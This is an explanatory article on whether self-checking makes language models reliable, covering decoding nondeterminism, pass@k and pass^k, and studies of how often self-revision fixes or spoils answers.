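# Does self-checking make language models reliable, or only change where and how often they err?

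## What it means for a language model to be reliable

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to answer questions, write software and operate other programs. Many of their answers are right, but some are wrong, often with no visible sign of the mistake. Researchers have therefore tried to make models check their own work by having them review an answer, compare several answers to the same question, or learn from their own judgments. Whether these procedures make a model reliable is disputed, partly because people use the word "reliable" differently. Some call a model reliable if it seldom errs, and others if it gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. A procedure can improve one of these properties without changing the other, or while making it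 worse.

### An answer is a draw from a distribution

A model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software around the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, states this formally: a generative model turns an input into a probability distribution over token sequences, and the output is one draw from that distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

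P(text | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

For a question with one right answer, a model's probability of being right is the combined probability of all the texts that contain that answer. This probability may be 99% for one question and 40% for the next, and a single reply gives very little information about it.

A setting called temperature controls how the software picks tokens. The model first computes a raw score for each token, and, as Real Python explains, the software divides the scores by the temperature T before it converts them into probabilities:

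probability of a token = exp(its score / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score / T) over all tokens

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1, the leading token has a probability of 73%. This rises to 99.3% at temperature 0.2 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. Temperature zero is shorthand for always taking the top-scoring token, also called greedy decoding.

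A low temperature favors the most probable token, whether or not that token leads to a right answer. It therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, although the usual advice, given on a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, is to use a low temperature for facts and code and a high one for creative writing. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports tests of language-model agents (models that act through tools, in several steps) on 500 software-repair tasks. With one set of tools, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 and 20.4% at temperature zero. For another model, Devstral-2, lowering the temperature from 0.2 to zero made no measurable difference. Users often cannot change the setting. According to Real Python, Anthropic's interface rejects any value other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

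### Why the text can change at temperature zero

A language model often gives different text for the same prompt under greedy decoding, although this method involves no random choice. Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at temperature 0.0.

The underlying cause is that computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round the rest away, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Horace He's 2025 article for Thinking Machines Lab, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it returns 0.1.

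He attributes the change in the order of addition between two identical requests to batching. A server handles many users' requests together, and the number in a batch rises and falls with traffic. When the batch is large, each core of the graphics processor (GPU) can carry out whole sums by itself, but when it is small, the software may split a sum across several cores to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. He rejects the common explanation that the order changes because the GPU's parallel cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits a thousand times in a row, and an ordinary pass through a language model contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

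To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. The new routines were slower, though the lab had not fully optimized them. In a separate speed test, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work.

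Rounding matters most where two tokens nearly tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding then picks a different word in each run, and everything after it may differ too. The paper tested four small models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one reasoning model, which writes out long chains of working before it answers, accuracy on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve setups, equivalent to about three of the contest's 30 problems. On a set of 500 problems, its standard deviation was about 1 point. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers nearly eliminated the variation.

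Small differences between an agent's runs grow because each step builds on the last. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 agent runs and found that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in scores.

### Four properties that people call reliability

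The *error rate* is the share of answers that are wrong, averaged over questions and attempts. *Consistency* means giving the same result when someone repeats or rewords a question, whether that result is right or wrong. *Deterministic output* is narrower and means that the same input always yields exactly the same text. *Guaranteed correctness* means that every accepted answer meets a stated specification, because a sound check has established it. A check is sound if it never accepts an answer that violates the specification.

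Suppose a model running on a server with the batching problem fixed names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Its output is deterministic and may well be consistent, but it is wrong every time. If a user rewords the question slightly, the model may answer Canberra. The output is still deterministic, since each wording always yields the same text, but the model is no longer consistent. In the Feynman experiment, the output was consistent but not deterministic. The model produced 80 different texts, but they didn't really disagree about where Feynman was born, since Queens is part of New York City.

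A system can guarantee that every answer it accepts is correct even if the model producing the answers is usually wrong. For example, a model could be asked for a number between 1 and 8,051 that divides 8,051 exactly, while a short program tries the division and discards every failure. The model may be wrong nineteen times out of twenty, but every answer the program accepts will be correct. The accepted answer may still vary from day to day, since both 83 and 97 qualify. Proof checkers test mathematical proofs in the same way. These checks guarantee only that an accepted answer meets the stated specification, not that the model will ever produce one.

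In everyday use, "reliable" mostly means both seldom wrong and consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary questions, defines reliability as consistently producing correct outputs. Consistency alone is not always desirable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be a poor one, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against making deterministic inference a goal at all.

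### Counting over several attempts: pass@k and pass^k

An average error rate conceals how the errors are distributed. Two measures bring this out. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k are. If a model answers a given question correctly with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = the average over questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k

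pass^k = the average over questions of p^k

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. At k = 1 both equal ordinary accuracy. pass@k became standard in tests of code generation, where a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. It describes what a user obtains only if there is a way to pick out the correct attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built around simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for situations where a customer who wants a refund gets one attempt, and the next customer with the same request should get the same treatment.

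Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate it. If they run a question n times and c runs succeed, the unbiased estimates, which they then average over questions, are

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 successes in 10 runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 70/210, or 33%. The tempting shortcut of raising the measured 80% to the fourth power gives 41%, which is too generous on average. For pass@k the shortcut errs in the other direction, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns against it for that reason.

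Two hypothetical models are each right 90% of the time. Model A has a 90% chance of being right on every question, while Model B is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 10% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 65.6% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency (0 to 1) | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row uses a formula from Rabanser and colleagues, the average of (2p − 1)² over all questions, where p is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. The result is 1 when the model is either always right or always wrong on each question, and 0 when it is right half the time on every question.

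Which model is better depends on how it is deployed. Asking the same question four times usually exposes Model A's mistakes, because its answers disagree, but never exposes Model B's. On the other hand, Rabanser and colleagues note that an operator can find a fixed set of failures and repair them or keep the model away from them, which isn't possible with unpredictable failures. An engineering guide from Anthropic illustrates pass^k, the chance of passing all k trials, with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and so passes three trials in a row only 42% of the time. The guide adds that by k = 10, pass@k, the chance of passing at least one trial, approaches 100% while pass^k falls to 0%. Model A follows the same pattern, but its pass^k falls more slowly. Its pass@10 is practically 100%, while its pass^10 is still 35% and its pass^50 is about half a percent. For Model B, both measures stay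 at 90% for every k.

Real systems lie in between. In one setup tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had carried the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would have been about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. If the agent had resembled Model B, both would have been 34.4%. So it nearly always solves some tasks, nearly always fails many, and solves others only on some attempts. Stronger systems also have tasks with mixed results. On *E-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-step tool use in realistic products, Kimi-K3 reached 87.6% on pass@3 and 58.8% on pass^3, so some attempts succeeded and others failed on about 29% of the tasks.

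### What "only shifting errors" could mean

A critic who says that self-checking only shifts the probabilities of error could mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

Self-checking may make errors rarer without making them impossible. If checking raised Model A from 90% to 95% on every question, its pass^4 would climb from 65.6% to 81.5%, but a long enough series of questions would still produce mistakes. Evidence for the improvement would be a lower error rate over repeated runs on questions that nobody used to tune the procedure. One run is not enough, because single runs of an unchanged agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the data from Bjarnason and colleagues, so a gain of 3 points could be luck. One wrong answer shows that errors remain possible. Even a thousand correct answers in a row would not rule them out, since that result is still compatible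 (at 95% confidence) with an error rate of 0.3%. Aviation regulators, as Rabanser and colleagues recount, aim for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Supporting a comparable figure per answer by testing alone would take about three billion answers without a failure, so anyone who needs that level has to rely on a sound check or a mathematical argument.

This is a fairly mild criticism. Most human work contains errors too, and reducing an error rate from 10% to 0.1% would be very valuable.

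It is more damaging if errors merely move from some questions to others. Two quantities describe the movement. The *harm rate* is the share of initially correct answers that revision makes wrong, and the *recovery rate* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. With an initial accuracy a, a harm rate h and a recovery rate r,

accuracy after revision = a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × r

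At 90% accuracy, a harm rate of 5% cancels a recovery rate of 45%, because a model that starts out more accurate has more correct answers to lose. Averages don't show which answers changed. If Model B started to fail on a different tenth of the questions, its error rate, pass@4 and pass^4 would all stay the same. Measuring the effect of a check therefore requires following each question from before the check to after it, and comparing the results with those from simply asking again. If Model A is asked everything twice with no checking, 9% of the questions go from right to wrong and another 9% go from wrong to right. Without that comparison, an experimenter would mistake this random variation for an effect of checking, with a harm rate of 10% and a recovery rate of 90%.

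The remaining possibility is that scattered errors turn into consistent ones. In the pure case, a procedure turns Model A into Model B, and the error rate stays at 10%. pass^4 rises from 65.6% to 90%, which looks like a large gain in reliability, but pass@4 falls from 99.99% to 90% because the right answer no longer appears at all on a tenth of the questions. The signs of this change are a rise in pass^k, a fall in pass@k, little change in the average, and wrong answers that increasingly agree with one another. These are *correlated errors*, mistakes that recur together across attempts, models or checks, so repetition does not cancel them. A user can end up worse off even though the error rate is unchanged, because the answers no longer show the disagreement that would have warned of a mistake.

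### The case for optimism and the case for doubt

The optimistic view of self-checking starts from an analogy with people. In Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Liangming Pan describes how a person finds a first solution, gets feedback by reflection or from elsewhere, and revises until the answer is right. Many researchers at first assumed that models could do the same. A better argument is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku or the factors of 8,051. Another is that wherever pass@k is well above single-attempt accuracy, the model already produces the right answer some of the time and only has to recognize it. Optimists can add that progress in general ability may be enough by itself to make models reliable, since a model that was always right would also be consistent.

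Rabanser and colleagues accept that last argument for models with perfect accuracy. They reply that models don't reach it, because the field keeps writing harder tests as they improve, and that two equally accurate models that still make errors can fail in quite different ways. Their reply is persuasive for difficult work, but less so for a fixed set of simple tasks, where accuracy might approach 100%.

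Sceptics of self-checking point out that a model reviews its answer with the same parameters, and the same gaps in its training, that produced the answer. Ryo Kamoi, whom Communications of the ACM also interviewed, sees detection as the bottleneck, because a model has to find a mistake before it can repair it. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a second look may only confirm the error.

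Majumdar gives a more general reason for doubt. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve, and proves that no model of any size can exceed it. The missing share may be information that someone could supply, such as a patient's test results, or a matter of taste with no settled value. A model cannot recover missing facts by rereading its own answer, because rereading adds no information about them. The ceiling measures information and does not translate directly into a percentage of correct answers. Majumdar puts it at 100% for arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code. Errors on these tasks come from the model rather than the question, and his theorem does not rule out correcting them by self-checking.

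Much of the disagreement depends on what a given check adds to the first answer. There are four main kinds of check. In revision, the model receives its own answer with an instruction to look for mistakes and writes a new version. Revision without information from tools, tests, people or answer keys is *unaided self-correction*, which papers call "intrinsic". In voting, software collects several answers to the same question and returns the most common one. In training, developers use a model's judgments of its own attempts to adjust its parameters, so the change carries over to later questions. With outside tools, a search engine, a test suite or a proof checker supplies a result that the model did not produce.

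## Asking a model to revise its own answer

A simple way to have a model check itself is to ask it a question, show it its answer and request a critique, and then request a new answer based on that critique. Some versions skip the critique and request a new answer straight away. A program can repeat the cycle with each new answer, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the critique lists no more problems.

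Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, give an example of a model successfully correcting its own answer. A host invites 16 friends, but a quarter of them will not come, so the host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, at $2 each. GPT-3.5, then one of OpenAI's main models, subtracted the absent guests and also multiplied by 0.75, which gave $18. When asked to find problems with its answer, it dropped one of the two reductions and reached the correct total of $24.

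Revision can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model was asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, with the options of a tree, a jar, pet shops, a field and a tropical forest. The model correctly chose the field. After the same request to find problems, it wrote that snakes live in forests too, and changed its answer to the tropical forest. Whether revision is worthwhile depends on how often it corrects wrong answers and how often it replaces right ones with wrong ones.

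### Early gains that depended on the answer key

The method became popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, by Aman Madaan and colleagues, one model wrote, criticized and rewrote its output over several rounds. In Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, a model wrote reflections on a failed attempt and used them in the next one. Geunwoo Kim and colleagues reported that a similar method, RCI, raised scores by about 7% on school mathematics problems and about 15% on commonsense questions.

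Later that year, Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined what triggered revisions in these experiments. In RCI and Reflexion, a program compared each answer with the answer key and prompted the model to revise only if the answer was wrong. Right answers were never revised, so the harm rate was zero by design. These gains do not carry over to ordinary use, because someone who already has the answer key has little reason to ask the model.

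The team then ran the procedure with and without the key, mostly using the original prompts and for at most two rounds. They used GSM8K (1,319 school mathematics problems), CommonSenseQA (1,221 five-option questions) and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one document and which the models had to answer from memory. They tested GPT-3.5 on all of these questions, and GPT-4 on a random 200 from each of the two larger sets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

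| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | One unaided round | Two unaided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

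All six scores rose with the answer key, but none rose without it. Two other models, tested only without the key, also lost accuracy. After two rounds of revision on GSM8K, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 90.0%, and Llama-2, an open model from Meta, fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

Even the gains made with the answer key owe less to reflection than they seem to, because a program can simply try another option whenever the key marks its answer wrong. GPT-3.5 initially got 75.8% of the five-option CommonSenseQA questions right. Picking at random among the untried options would fix a quarter of its original mistakes in the first round and another quarter in the second, raising the score to 87.9%. With its critiques, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%.

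Some of the losses without the answer key are too small to mean much. The team tried three critique prompts on GPT-4-Turbo. The mildest, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain, lowered the GSM8K score from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question out of 200. The tests are good evidence that revision didn't help these models on reasoning problems, but weaker evidence that it always does harm.

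Self-Refine had a different flaw. One of its tasks was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompts did not clearly ask for all of them until the critique stage. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and the original prompts, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement into the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% at the first attempt and 75.1% after revision.

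A revision method that beats the first answer may still be a poor use of computing time, because the same requests could be used in other ways. One round of revision takes three requests, and two rounds take five. In a related GSM8K test, copies of GPT-3.5 that criticized one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

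In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues extended this criticism to the wider literature. They call an experiment unrealistic if it relies on information that no user would have, such as the answer key. They call it unfair if it starts from a worse first answer than the model could have given. Self-Refine is again an example, because in some tasks its first prompt contained worked examples with wrong labels while its revision prompt had proper instructions. Studies of toxic text often measured how well a model could clean up a reply without first asking it for a harmless one.

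After setting such experiments aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which models successfully corrected their own answers on general tasks through prompting alone, without outside help. They made an exception for tasks in which checking is far easier than answering. If a model has to name some politicians born in New York, it can check the names one at a time. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and it is easy to see whether the result is right. They also found that self-correction worked better with reliable feedback from outside tools, and in models trained on large amounts of correction data.

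The models in these tests are now several generations old, so the scores are history. The arithmetic behind them applies to any model.

### When a round of revision pays

If Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first answers, the formula for accuracy after revision given earlier means that one round changes the accuracy by

change = (1 − Acc₀) × recovery rate − Acc₀ × harm rate

Repairs and harm cancel when

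Acc₀ = recovery rate ÷ (recovery rate + harm rate)

Below this break-even accuracy, revision helps. Above it, revision hurts.

Suppose that revision spoils 2% of a model's right answers and repairs 30% of its wrong ones. Revision then raises accuracy only if the model starts below 93.75% (0.30 ÷ 0.32). A model that starts at 60% gains 12 points from repaired answers and loses 1.2 from spoiled ones, so it ends at 70.8%. A model that starts at 95% gains 1.5 points and loses 1.9, so it ends at 94.6%.

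Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens over many rounds. They use two measures that the same group had introduced in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025). The confidence level, CL, is the probability that a right answer stays right, which equals 1 minus the harm rate. The critique score, CS, is the probability that a wrong answer becomes right, which is the recovery rate. If neither changes from round to round, the accuracy after round t depends only on the accuracy after the round before:

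Acc_t = CL × Acc_(t−1) + CS × (1 − Acc_(t−1))

The accuracy settles at the level where a further round makes no difference. Calling this level Upp, and putting it on both sides of the equation, gives

Upp = CS ÷ (1 − CL + CS)

This is the break-even accuracy again, in different symbols. Subtracting Upp from both sides of the round-by-round equation shows that each round multiplies the remaining distance to Upp by the same factor, α = CL − CS. After t rounds, therefore,

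Acc_t = Upp − α^t × (Upp − Acc₀)

If revision makes 2% of right answers wrong and corrects 30% of wrong ones, CL is 0.98, CS is 0.30, and α, the difference between them, is 0.68. Each round therefore removes about a third of the remaining distance between the model's accuracy and the level where it settles.

| Rounds of revision | Start at 60% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 95.0% |
| 1 | 70.8% | 94.6% |
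| 2 | 78.1% | 94.3% |
| 5 | 88.8% | 93.9% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 93.8% |

Both models end up at 93.75% accuracy, whatever accuracy they start with. A model that starts above this level becomes less accurate as it approaches it, although Yang and colleagues call it the upper bound.

Individual answers keep changing after accuracy levels off. At 93.75% accuracy, each further round turns about 1.9% of all answers from right to wrong and about the same share from wrong to right. Stopping after twenty-one rounds instead of twenty therefore gives the same error rate but partly different mistakes. In this model, revision reduces errors while accuracy is below the limit, and after that it only changes which answers are wrong.

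The formula also accounts for the early successes, because an answer key makes the harm rate zero. CL is then 1 and the limit is 100%, however low the recovery rate. The model that starts at 60% and repairs 30% of its mistakes per round would reach 93.3% after five rounds and 98.9% after ten.

### Whether the rates stay constant

All of this assumes that the harm and recovery rates are the same in every round. To test their formula, Yang and colleagues measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested eight models, most of them small, on eight test sets, though not in every combination. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy. However, Llama-3-8B was the only model for which they checked that the rates themselves hold steady. Their procedure also makes steady rates more likely, because the model saw only its latest answer in each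 round.

Other data fit constant rates less well. With one of the critique prompts that Huang and colleagues tried, Llama-2's accuracy on CommonSenseQA fell from 64.0% to 24.0% in the first round, then rose to 43.0% in the second. For constant rates to produce those figures, the model would have to abandon 93% of its right answers and correct 54% of its wrong ones in each round. It seems more likely that many of the answers that changed from right to wrong in the first round changed back in the second.

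*Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in ten-round conversations on 3,270 yes/no questions. Judging from the paper's single-round results, GPT-3.5 changed about 39% of its answers when asked whether it was sure. At that rate, it would change a typical answer about four times in ten rounds. In the ten-round conversations, it changed 81.3% of its answers more than six times. The model apparently changed its answers more often as the conversation went on, which a formula with constant rates cannot describe.

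Forecasts of repeated review can be wrong when some mistakes are easier to correct than others, even if the correction rate for each question stays constant. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and never changes a right answer to a wrong one. Of its 40 mistakes, 20 are slips that each review corrects 60% of the time, and 20 come from false beliefs that review never corrects. The first round corrects 12 of the 40 mistakes, a recovery rate of 30%. The rate then falls to 17% in the second round and 8% in the third, because fewer of the remaining mistakes are slips. A forecast that assumed a constant 30% rate would put the final accuracy at 100%, but it can't rise above 80%.

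Yang and colleagues let the rates differ between questions in the first part of their derivation and assume constant averages only when they move to a whole test set. Their formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of change and to the next few rounds, but a measurement from one round can overstate what a long series will achieve.

### Harm and recovery in 29 open models

In September 2026, Zhang of Nokia Bell Labs published a much larger set of measurements in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* The study compared first and revised answers from 29 models with downloadable weights on three tests: GSM8K, BoolQ (3,270 yes/no questions about a short passage) and Corr2Cause (2,246 questions on whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). It covered 82 of the 87 possible pairings of a model with a test.

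Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 model-benchmark pairings. Losses were most common on BoolQ, where accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. For a few pairings, Zhang gives full counts of the answers that changed, which can be used to calculate the break-even accuracy.

| Model and test | First accuracy | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Break-even accuracy | Change in points |
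|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 93.6% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 86.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92.0% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 64.6% | +25.5 |

The Llama-3.1-70B row shows that a good recovery rate doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Revision repaired more than a third of this model's mistakes, a larger share than for OLMo-3.1-32B, but still lowered its accuracy. The model started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones, so spoiling even a small share of the right answers could outweigh the repairs.

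The smaller Llama model had the largest gain in the table and by far the highest harm rate. Revision corrected 381 of its wrong answers but spoiled 44 of the 230 that had been right, or 19.1%. The gain depends on the model's very low starting accuracy of 17.4%, which is suspect. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured 81.6% for the same model on a sample of the same test, without revision. If the model had started at 81.6%, revision with the harm and recovery rates in Zhang's data would have lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. The 17.4% probably reflects the prompt, the length limit or the way a program extracted the answers more than the model's ability to do school arithmetic. If so, some of the 381 corrections may have fixed only the format of the answer.

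Answer formatting may also explain some of the worst losses. Devstral-2, a large coding model, dropped from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. So either the model systematically reversed its answers, or the scoring program could not read many of the revised answers and counted them as wrong.

Zhang also tested five wordings of the request on BoolQ with eleven models, keeping each model's first answers the same. Two wordings urged the model to stay with its answer, two urged it to switch, and a neutral one asked for a quick double-check and added "Don't change the answer unless contradicted by the question." All five lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one least. Stronger encouragement to switch increased changes from right to wrong more than changes from wrong to right.

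One response is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to ask for a revision, using signals from the first answer such as how much probability the model had given it and whether it had the required format. Skipping some revisions also saves computation. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective revision raised it to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective revision left it at 56.1%. Zhang then had a program choose, for each model and test, between never revising, always revising and revising selectively. Accuracy still ended below that of the first answers in 10 of the 82 pairings. Training the classifier also requires questions with known answers.

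Zhang acknowledges gaps in the records behind these figures. Only two of the 82 pairings had answer-by-answer files that allowed a full recount, and both recounts found problems. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers on GSM8K both before and after revision because the scoring rule kept the first answer unless the model clearly asked for a change, and it kept 432 first answers by default. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 27 right answers and lost 31, but about half of its first attempts had hit the length limit before the model finished. For Llama-3.1-70B on GSM8K, accuracy fell after revision from about 35.5% to 8.3% in one set of records but rose slightly to 36.1% in another.

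The figures for selective revision are the least reliable. Zhang could not confirm for every result that the classifier's test questions were separate from those used to tune it, and calls these results exploratory. The count of 39 losses in 82 is more reliable, though it too comes from summaries of runs with differing prompts and settings. The study leaves out the leading commercial models and has no difficult modern test. It supports the claim that the effect of revision varies greatly between setups, but it does not give a harm rate that can be applied to the strongest models of late 2026.

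### Why the studies disagree

The wording of the request may greatly affect how much accuracy a model loses when it revises its answers. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 83.9% to 82.9%. A year earlier, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had used the prompt "Are you sure? Think and answer again." with the same model and questions. Accuracy fell from 69.6% to 49.2%, and the model overturned 58.8% of its right answers. Wording is the most obvious difference between the two requests, but it may not explain the whole gap, because the first scores also differ.

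The same prompt hurt stronger models less. The harm rate was 28.5% for DeepSeek-V3, 13.2% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, but all three still lost accuracy. The researchers also compared "Are you sure?" with "You are wrong." by tracking the probabilities of the right and wrong answers across the layers of Llama-3-8B. The two prompts had nearly the same effect. A request to reconsider contains no new facts, but the model may still respond as if it were evidence that its answer was wrong.

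Liu and colleagues argue that the negative results of 2023 were partly an artifact of the prompts and sampling settings used. Telling the model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so they recommend asking whether the answer is the most appropriate one, without hinting either way. They also recommend setting the temperature to zero, because a review ends in a verdict. If the model gives a 70% probability to "my answer is right", sampling at temperature 1 will produce the opposite verdict three times in ten, while temperature zero always produces the more likely one.

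Their own results support half of the argument. With neutral wording at temperature zero, GPT-3.5 no longer lost much of its accuracy on CommonSenseQA, as it had in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Its accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.00% in one variant and to 76.49% in another, which is one and seven more correct answers out of 1,221. Careful wording therefore prevented the loss but barely improved accuracy. Temperature cannot be the main explanation for the earlier losses, because Huang and colleagues ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero and both lost accuracy.

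A second source of disagreement is how much reasoning the first answer contained. Models usually do better when they write out their reasoning before they answer, a technique called chain of thought. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a first prompt that did not ask for reasoning, and it scored 75.35%. A review that made it reason before giving a verdict raised the score to 75.92%, the same as its first-attempt score when the first prompt asked for reasoning. In that case the review found no errors that ordinary reasoning would have missed, and it used more computation than asking for reasoning at the start.

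Of the larger studies, the most favorable to self-correction is CorrectBench, in which Tie and colleagues tested eleven correction methods on seven kinds of question, with roughly 100 questions of each kind. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy by 22.1 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes checking questions about its own answer and then answers them, raised it by 18.9. On GSM8K both methods gained between 5 and 6 points. But average accuracy on GPQA before revision was only 18.6%, below the 25% expected from random guessing among the four options GPQA normally offers. Something in the initial setup was probably lowering the models' scores, and part of the gain may come from fixing that problem.

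CorrectBench also reports large losses. Reflexion without its usual outside tools cut accuracy by 18.8 points on GSM8K and 16.1 on commonsense questions. RCI, which had strong results in 2023 with an answer key, gained half a point on GSM8K and lost 3.7 on commonsense questions. DeepSeek-V3 had some of the highest first scores, and unaided revision barely changed them. Tie and colleagues suggest that models trained in long reasoning already do much of their checking before giving a first answer.

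The break-even formula explains part of the pattern. Tie and colleagues sorted answers from different models into right and wrong ones and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, review them with Chain-of-Verification. On GPQA, it corrected 31.6% of the wrong answers and changed 8.1% of the right ones to wrong ones. On AQUA, a set of mathematics questions, the rates were similar, at 36.0% and 8.0%. But Claude's own initial accuracy was 32.3% on GPQA and 81.3% on AQUA. If the rates apply to its own answers, revision would add about 19 percentage points on GPQA and a quarter of a point on AQUA. Whether self-correction appears to work can therefore depend on which test a researcher chooses.

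Some answers are much easier to check than others. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026) chose the tasks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* with this in mind. In their clearest case, the model receives a logical formula of many short clauses, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false or x₃ is true", and has to find true and false values that satisfy every clause. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the clauses in turn, which is what the revision prompt told the model to do.

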